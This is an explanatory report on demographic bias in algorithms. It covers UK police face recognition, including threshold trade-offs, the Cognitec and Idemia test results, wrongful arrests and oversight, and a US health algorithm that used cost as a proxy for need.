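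With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two more, and it could not process the picture in the remaining search. With so few errors, no group could do noticeably worse than another. But without a threshold, every non-mated search returns a list of innocent people, so this result does not measure false matches.

The picture changes once there is a threshold. The table gives both rates at three settings.

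| Group | False positives at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 | Correct identifications at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
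| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

In 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, 99 return a false candidate at a threshold of 0.8, 12 at 0.85 and none at 0.9. In 1,000 such searches for white men, none return a false candidate at any of these thresholds. At lower thresholds, false candidates become common for everyone, but the rates remain unequal. At 0.7, the rate is 71.6 per cent for Black women and 8.4 per cent for white men.

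Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the disparity from false matches to missed ones. The right-hand side of the table shows that correct identification of Black men falls from 98.9 per cent to 83.0 per cent. At 0.9, the software therefore misses about one in six of the Black men it should find, compared with one in a hundred Asian men.

Disparities in false matches and in missed matches harm different people. A false match can bring suspicion on an innocent person whose photo is in the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed misidentification. A missed match does little harm to the person searched for, who may even escape justice because of it, but it harms the investigation and any victim of the crime. Shifting the disparity from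 false matches to missed matches may therefore be an improvement, but the resulting harm would still be unequal.

A threshold of 0.85 seems a reasonable compromise on these figures. At that setting, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positives between groups. But the rate for Black women was still 12 false candidates per 1,000 searches, and a test with so few people can easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a system is more likely to pass when the test includes fewer people.

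At 0.8 the evidence is much firmer. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 15 per cent, but even the lower figure is far above the rate for Black men or white people. Home Office tests in 2022 also found more false positives for women than for men, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. At 0.9, the lower rate of correct identification for Black people as a whole is statistically significant, while the difference between Black men and Black women narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.051).

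The test conditions were easier than those in real police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often start with images from security cameras, doorbells and social media. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, and when software compares the probe to every stored photograph, false matches increase with the size of the database. The percentages in the table can therefore be used to compare groups, but they are a poor guide to how often a real search goes wrong.

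### The effect of who is searched for

The table gives every group equal weight, but police do not search for equal numbers of people from each group. The laboratory calculated what the results would be if the people in the probe images had the same mix of groups as people arrested in England and Wales. False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person searched for, so the mix affects who appears on the lists.

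The next table shows who ranked first in non-mated searches that returned a candidate at a threshold of 0.7. The shares of searches in the middle column follow from the arrest numbers the laboratory used.

| Group | Share of false top candidates, equal searches | Share of searches, arrest mix | Share of false top candidates, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
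| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

When each demographic group is searched for equally often, Black women make up 37 per cent of the false top candidates and white men 4 per cent. When searches match the demographic mix of arrests, the shares are 9 and 29 per cent. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that who is searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

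The mix of people arrested matters to anyone whose photograph is on file, because it affects whose photographs are wrongly matched. The test database held equal numbers of photographs of each group, so when searches followed the arrest mix, a photograph of a white man was about three times as likely as one of a Black woman to be wrongly returned as the top match. The algorithm's bias still shows, because white men outnumber Black women by 68 to 1 in the arrest figures but by only about 3 to 1 among the false candidates. Both the arrest mix and the algorithm's bias work against Asian men, who account for 7 per cent of the searches and 27 per cent of the false candidates.

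If police searched for members of one group more often than that group's share of offenders justified, innocent members of the group would appear on more candidate lists, even if the algorithm treated all faces alike. Testing the software alone cannot detect this.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and found no errors for any group over a wide range of match thresholds. Idemia's scores run much higher than Cognitec's. The right person always scored at least 3,981, and no wrong person scored more than 3,051. With any threshold between those numbers, every search for someone in the database returned the right person, and no search for someone missing from it returned anybody.

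Outside that range the disparities reappear. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.6 per cent for Black men, although differences of this size between the ethnic groups and sexes were not statistically significant. At 7,727, which is too strict, the software found 90.2 per cent of Black women and 95.3 per cent of Black men. Black women had the most errors at both extremes. Some faces may still be harder for Idemia's algorithm to match, but it separates right from wrong matches so well that a sensible threshold avoids the disparities.

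A system that makes no errors in a test on 401 people could still make them in use. If no errors occur among 60 Black women, the true share who would cause one could still be as high as 5 per cent. The wide gap between the scores for correct and incorrect matches suggests that the true share is much lower. A larger database and worse photographs would narrow the gap, though the 2019 NIST study found that false positives from Idemia's search algorithm hardly depended on the size of the database. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to monitor the algorithm in use, which will provide better evidence than another test on the same photographs.

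The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cognitec. The police were using version 5.5 of its software, from 2020, and the company had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's one-to-one tests, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 per cent with a 2018 Cognitec algorithm to 0.5 per cent with a 2024 one. A separate test of the newest version might have produced much better results.

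### Proposed causes

**Training data.** A network trained on few faces from one group may be worse at telling members of that group apart. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists this as a possible cause of false matches. The best evidence comes from the 2019 study, in which several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Those developers presumably trained on more East Asian faces.

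The evidence is indirect, since Grother and colleagues used the developer's location as a clue to training data they could not examine. They did not retrain any algorithm on a different mix of faces, and they say they did not investigate causes. A shortage of examples is also a less obvious explanation for the higher error rates among women. Those appeared with most of the algorithms and sets of photographs, so developers everywhere would need to have had too few pictures of women.

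Developers' goals may matter as much as their data. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that developers who entered NIST's tests had a strong incentive to reduce missed matches overall. Equal false match rates across groups were not part of the target, and NIST says that developers do not train their algorithms to equalise them. If these goals contributed to the disparity, it is partly a failure of specification. Some algorithms have only small disparities, which shows that differences between faces do not make large ones inevitable.

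A camera set for light skin can underexpose dark skin, so the picture loses detail, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Both problems cause missed matches because they make it harder to recognise the person in a second photograph.

In the 2019 study, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches in American mugshots, which follow a standard for lighting and pose. In border photographs, which staff take quickly and in poorer conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The difference may come from how the photographs were taken, but the mugshot result could also reflect how much time had passed between the two photographs of each person.

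Exposure cannot be the main reason false match rates are unequal, because they are just as unequal in excellent photographs. It might explain some of the missed matches among Black men in the British test, where most of the pictures were taken in uncontrolled lighting, but the laboratory did not test this.

**Database make-up.** NIST gives a simple example of how the database affects the result. Suppose a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the algorithm wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. It never confuses a woman with a man. The expected number of false matches in one search is

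- for a woman, 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2
- for a man, 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

Therefore, 18 per cent of searches for a woman return at least one false candidate, compared with less than 1 per cent of searches for a man, although the database contains four times as many men. The larger number of men reduces a hundredfold difference between the sexes to a 25-fold one, whereas a database with more women than men would have increased the difference.

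The reference database in the British test had equal numbers of each group, so an imbalance there cannot explain the test's results. The 9.9 per cent error rate for Black women must come from the algorithm, the volunteers or their photographs.

The British figures also show two kinds of disparity. Black women had a higher rate of correct identification than Black men at 0.9, and far more false matches at 0.8. Their scores seem to run higher for right and wrong matches alike, so a higher threshold for women would bring the two groups closer. But the software did worse on Black people as a whole than on white people by both measures, with more false matches at 0.8 and fewer correct identifications at 0.9. No separate threshold for Black people would fix that. At 0.8 the software identified 98.7 per cent of white people with a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent, and none of the five settings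 in the laboratory's results gives Black people figures as good.

### Conflicting measures of fairness

Some unequal error rates are unavoidable. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova studied the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. She proved that if two groups have different *base rates* (the share of members who do what the score predicts), and a positive prediction is equally reliable for both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same rate of missed cases unless the predictions are perfect.

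Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A half will reoffend, and in group B a fifth will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Reliability of a flag | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
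| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the score finds the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as such a person in group B. The numbers have to come out this way because

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

where *p* is the base rate, *v* is the reliability of a flag and *t* is the share of reoffenders flagged. If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ.

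The court could be stricter about flagging people in group A, until it flags only 5 per cent of those who will not reoffend, which is 25 people. For 80 per cent of flags to still be correct, it could then flag only 100 people who will reoffend. The two groups would have equal false positive rates, but the score would miss 80 per cent of group A's reoffenders and 20 per cent of group B's.

This looks very like what happened when the threshold in the British test went from 0.8 to 0.9, but the theorem did not make that disparity inevitable, because its conditions do not hold there. In a face search, the base rate is the share of searches in which the person is in the database. The laboratory's testers controlled this themselves by including or leaving out each volunteer's portrait, and they ran both kinds of search with every group. The base rates therefore could not differ enough to account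 for the results.

Matches were also less reliable for some groups than for others. In 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, 994 would return the right person and 99 would return only a wrong one, so about 9 per cent of the matches would be false. For Black men the figures would be 989 and 4, or 0.4 per cent. The court in Chouldechova's paper had to give up equal error rates to keep its flags equally reliable, but the police software had neither equal error rates nor equally reliable matches.

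In real police work, matches would be equally reliable for Black women and Black men only if the odds that the person searched for is in the database were roughly 25 times as high for Black women. Nothing in the laboratory's report suggests that they are, and its arrest figures include more than eight times as many Black men as Black women.

The theorem also doesn't apply to predictions without errors. Face recognition can come close to having none, because two photographs already either show the same person or don't when the software compares them, whereas predicting whether a defendant will reoffend concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Idemia's algorithm made no errors on the laboratory's photographs.

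## How police use of face recognition turns errors into harm

A false match causes harm only when someone acts on it. Officers could still hurt people with Idemia's accurate software if they arrested whoever it ranked first. Thorough checks of every candidate would keep the harm small even with Cognitec's less accurate software. *Deployment* means putting a system to use in a particular place, with particular settings and procedures.

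British police use face recognition in three ways. In a *retrospective* search, the kind the National Physical Laboratory tested, an operator checks the candidate list and passes any match to the investigating officer, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In *live* face recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a *watchlist* of people the police are looking for and alerts nearby officers to a match. In an *operator-initiated* check, an officer photographs someone in the street and runs a search from a phone.

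A false match has different consequences in live and retrospective searches. After a false live alert, an officer can ask the person who they are on the spot. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, told Liberty Investigates that police detained him for 30 minutes after such an alert while he proved his identity. A retrospective search can return someone who lives hundreds of miles away and doesn't know that police are interested in them, so they may have no chance to explain until officers arrive to arrest them.

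### The threshold reversal of 2024

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that their retrospective face search software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the threshold for a match.

The council reversed the order the following month. According to documents that Liberty Investigates and the Guardian obtained, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of the bias. But forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

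The higher threshold therefore removed three-quarters of the leads. In the laboratory's later test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed only about 7 per cent of correct identifications. If police searches lost a similar share of correct identifications, nearly all the leads removed must have been false.

They probably did not behave like that. If no false leads remained at the higher threshold, all 14 leads per 100 searches were correct. The number of correct leads at the lower threshold then depends on what share of them were still returned at the higher threshold.

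| Share of correct leads that survived | Correct leads before, per 100 searches | False leads before | Correct leads lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93%, as in the laboratory | 15 | 41 | 1 |
| 50% | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| 25% | 56 | 0 | 42 |

In the first row, the police lost one correct lead and removed 41 false ones, while in the last they lost 42 correct leads without removing any false ones. The true figure could be anywhere between. Police pictures are poorer than the laboratory's, so a stricter threshold probably loses more correct matches, while the larger police database adds false ones. Outsiders can't settle this from the laboratory's results because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold they were using.

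Scottish figures suggest that many leads don't produce a confirmed match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a match in 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2 per cent. The Police National Database produced 57 of these matches, and a database of child abuse images produced the rest. The review counted only matches with evidence behind them, while the 56 per cent includes every search that returned a possible match. Scottish police may also search with different pictures or keep worse records of their successes. Even so, if most of the possible matches behind the 56 per cent were correct, the Scottish figure would probably be higher than 2 per cent.

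The forces complained about the number of leads, which is a poor proxy for crimes solved when choosing a threshold, because a false lead counts as much as a correct one. To know whether the reversal was justified, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were correct. If the last row of the table is closest to the truth, the forces had a serious reason to object, since the people they failed to find could include rapists. But the reversal would still have left women and Black people with a disproportionate share of the false matches.

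### The inspectors and the data regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, did not hear about the bias for more than a year. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), ICO deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, since the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about their use of data.

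When the Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025, it asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine retrospective face recognition searches. Earlier that year, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a face recognition result was intelligence rather than evidence, and so required further enquiries before they acted on it. Others knew this but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. These findings appear in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026),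 which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

The inspectors also found operators searching with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still appear on candidate lists, a risk the law was meant to spare them. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

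Police forces ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for someone to check. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports these figures from the inspectorate. The share was 56 per cent in 2024, but the two counts may not cover the same searches, so the rise does not show that police have lowered the threshold further. CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches. Without a record, a person cannot find out that a search made them a suspect, and an inspector cannot count how often this happens.

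The ICO's audits gave similar results. It examined retrospective searches in Leicestershire and audited Essex Police, who had already paused their live cameras because of possible problems with accuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In August 2026 it published a report on a sample of forces, with mixed results (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Forces complied better with data protection law in live deployments than in retrospective searches (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). The ICO wanted better training and senior oversight, clearer records, and checks on accuracy and bias.

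Retrospective searches get less public attention than street cameras, which may be one reason they have weaker controls. They also create more opportunity for a false match to develop into a case against somebody.

### Three wrongful arrests in the United States

American police may arrest someone only if they have *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, on officers who treated possible matches from face recognition searches as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate.

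One case began in November 2023, when a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The Jacksonville sheriff's office searched for the man's face using face recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a 93 per cent match. That figure was a similarity score, not a 93 per cent probability that he was the man. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Police put his photograph in a line-up, two witnesses picked it out, and officers arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

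In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks. A face recognition search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. A detective compared the bank's pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs, and wrote that her face, build and hair matched. Nobody telephoned her before US marshals arrested her in July. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, when she had been in custody for more than five months.

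The first such arrest to become widely known was in January 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches. Michigan State Police had run a face recognition search on a frame from the shop's security video and returned an old licence photograph of him. They warned in capital letters in their report that the result was only a lead, not probable cause. A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

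After each search, the police checked the match further, but only by appearance. Such a check is weak because the search has already selected for resemblance. If an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of 19 million photographs will still return about 19 strangers who all look like the person in the picture. A witness who then sees one of them in a line-up with five people chosen by other means will naturally pick the lookalike.

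Lipps's bank records were a better check because they did not depend on her appearance, and they existed before her arrest. A few telephone calls could have spared her months in jail, so the decision to seek a warrant without making them is hard to excuse.

### Whether human review catches false matches

The Home Office told Liberty Investigates that people are involved at every step and that trained officers carefully review the results. Its *Summary* of the Cognitec test reported that the police were confident their training and procedures protect the public from the bias.

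This confidence must take into account *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion more than the evidence justifies. A person may act on a wrong suggestion, or overlook something because the computer did not flag it. The bias can affect anyone whose job is to approve a machine's output, including clinicians who review an insurer's automated refusals.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even without a computer's suggestion. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. For adult faces, the participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did 20 percentage points better.

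Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a decision on the pair, which they believed had come from a computer or from another person. Their ratings moved towards that decision by a full step on the scale, whichever source they believed it had come from. They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as volunteers who saw no decision, so they had apparently looked just as carefully. But a "match" label made them more willing to accept a match.

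Volunteers in an experiment have less reason to be careful than an officer who may arrest someone, and they cannot check an alibi. These results therefore apply to the operator who compares the faces, and are weak evidence about a full investigation. They show that an experienced employee who is given the list can still choose the wrong face. The difference between passport officers and examiners suggests that forces should ask what training an operator has had, as well as whether an operator reviews the list at all.

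Human review can also reduce errors without reducing the disparity between groups. Suppose an operator correctly rejects four in five false candidates, whatever group they belong to. At a threshold of 0.8 in the British test, that would cut the false candidates in 1,000 searches for people not in the database from 99 to about 20 for Black women, and from about one to fewer than one for white women. The ratio between the two groups would stay the same. To narrow it, the operator would have to be better at rejecting false candidates for Black women than for white women.

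By November 2025, British police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to documents that Liberty Investigates obtained. They had run more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. If arrests like Lipps's were common in Britain, at least a few would probably have reached the courts or the newspapers. British operators may well be better at rejecting false candidates than the American cases suggest.

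But the record covers only the errors that forces noticed and reported. It leaves out an unknown number of people whom police questioned and let go. The procedure also protects people only if officers follow it, and the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence is difficult to reconcile with the Home Office's assurance.

### Arrests and false alerts from live cameras

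Retrospective searches also help police solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, and can help them identify missing or dead people. The police updated their search algorithm in 2021, and in Home Office tests the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, according to Liberty Investigates. Police would lose those matches if they stopped using the technology because of its errors.

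The strongest police figures come from live cameras. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. The arrests are a clear benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because the Home Office does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

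The Metropolitan Police counted one false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon. Outsiders could not check this figure when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reported it, because the police had not released the full evaluation. In Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is one false alert for about every 153,000 faces, or about every 14 arrests. The second figure is more useful to an officer who has just received an alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

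The number of false alerts depends heavily on the size of the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that the software Essex Police had used wrongly matched 1 in 5,700 people who were not on the watchlist when it held 18,000 people, and 1 in 57,000 when it held 1,800. If half a million people who were not on the watchlist walked past, the longer list would produce about 88 false alerts and the shorter one about 9. Police can therefore cut false alerts by nine-tenths by shortening the watchlist, without changing the software.

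The Essex software also recognised 94 per cent of Black men on the watchlist, compared with 86 per cent of white men, although differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a wanted white man is more likely than a wanted Black man to walk past the cameras unnoticed.

In operator-initiated checks, officers choose whom to photograph, whereas live cameras scan everyone who passes. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those South Wales Police chose for such checks in 2025, compared with about 7 per cent of the population. The difference could reflect biased choices by officers, or where and when they used the tool, but it does not come from the algorithm, which does not choose whom to photograph.

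The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* announces a court judgment that the force's policy on live cameras complies with human rights law and contains effective safeguards. The judgment concerned live cameras in London, so it does not address the inspectors' criticisms of retrospective searches.

### The planned legislation

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office announced new laws on police use of face recognition. An independent watchdog will monitor police forces and could ask a court to stop one from using the technology. Developers' products will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plans to similar technologies and to other public bodies.

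The Home Office had expected the replacement for the Cognitec algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but it will now be available to forces in 2027. Investigators using better software will still need to learn that a candidate is only a lead.

The announcement includes no rule on who sets the threshold or what further evidence police need before they arrest a candidate. Such rules could come later in the government's promised statutory code of practice. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked which safeguards Parliament would write into law and which it would leave to the code. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill when he wrote on 17 November.

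## Health cost used as a measure of health need

Unlike a face recognition program that returns the wrong person, a widely used American health algorithm succeeded at its task, which was to predict how much patients would cost. Hospitals used its predictions to find the patients who most needed help, but the most expensive patients are not always the sickest.

### How the algorithm chose patients

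Many American hospitals and insurers run *care-management programmes*, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their regular doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest health needs and assume that these patients will benefit most.

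Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these programs. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. The program uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The predicted cost serves as a risk score. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors received details of the other patients in the top 45 per cent and decided whether to enrol them.

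Cost seemed a reasonable measure of need because sicker patients usually cost more and insurance claims record costs for every patient. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. A simple target can also be easier for developers to defend. A data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) accepted that a model inferring a hidden quantity from several indicators would be more valid, but used a single outcome because colleagues regarded it as "hard data".

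Patients incur health costs only when they receive care. *Measurement and Fairness* points out that people with similar needs but different access to care will therefore have different past costs. A patient who can't take time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors will have lower costs than an equally ill patient who can get to appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

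### The racial gap at the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later costs and medical records. Outsiders rarely get all this data for a commercial product.

At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These results matter because a count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed.

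The algorithm's cost predictions, however, were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The gap in illness arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

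The second figure is probably higher than a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, and never moved up a sick white patient with a low score. Another experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could gain. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the target. One predicted total costs, another *avoidable costs* (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

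| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models were fairly similar in accuracy on both targets, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one.

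Doctors who reviewed the scores did not correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have produced a figure of 18.3 per cent, which is not significantly different. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

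A small example shows why better prediction does not solve the problem. Suppose patients with good access to care cost $2,500 a year for each chronic condition, patients with poor access cost $1,500, and half of all patients have good access. Ana has four conditions and good access. Ben also has four conditions, but his access is poor because he has two jobs and lives far from a clinic. Carl has three conditions and good access. The programme has two places.

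| Patient | Chronic conditions | Actual cost | Cost predicted from conditions alone | Cost predicted from conditions and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Ben | 4 | $6,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Carl | 3 | $7,500 | $6,000 | $7,500 |

If a model's only input is the number of conditions a patient has, its best prediction is the average cost of patients with that number. Its predictions are wrong for all three patients, but the places go to Ana and Ben, who are the most ill. When the developers add information about access, the model predicts every cost exactly, and Ben's place goes to Carl. Adding records from a million more patients would not change this, because people like Ben do cost less.

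Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose a model predicts a proxy for the true outcome, and we are considering adding an input. Among people with the same existing inputs, the new input tends to rise with the proxy but either tends to fall with the true outcome or is uncorrelated with it. Leaving the new input out then gives better predictions of the true outcome, provided that the model's prediction is linear in that input. In the example, the new input is access, which raises cost but is unrelated to illness among patients with the same number of conditions. The result requires the proxy to be systematically wrong. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random error, extra information generally helps.

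Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, while the other had 128, all about current health. However many places the program had, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. A hospital that has only costs to use as a target can therefore reduce the harm from that poor target by giving the model less information.

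### Biased targets, biased inputs and weak models

A *weak model* predicts its own target badly, perhaps because it had too few training examples, and more data can help. A model has *biased inputs* when its measurements are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and can overestimate it in patients with darker skin. A model that uses these readings may underestimate how ill those patients are, even if its target is right. Better devices would fix this.

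A model has a *biased target* when the quantity it predicts differs from the one people want in a way that affects some groups more than others. The evidence in Obermeyer's study suggests that the target was the source of the bias. The model predicted cost well for both groups, and race was not among its inputs. When the researchers changed the target but kept the same inputs and training method, the racial make-up of the highest-scoring patients changed sharply.

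Other cases are harder to classify. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but all are common in the records of people who use a lot of healthcare. The checklist treats this as a fault in the model's design. The target may also be at fault, because strokes are recorded only if they are diagnosed, and people who see doctors often are more likely to be diagnosed. In that case, a model that predicted the target more accurately might rely on the irrelevant inputs even more.

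Ordinary accuracy tests miss a biased target, so *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that compares an algorithm's errors on different outcomes. Developers name at least one acceptable outcome and one that the algorithm should not be predicting. The algorithm passes if its average error, adjusted to be comparable across outcomes, is reliably larger for the unacceptable outcome than for every acceptable one.

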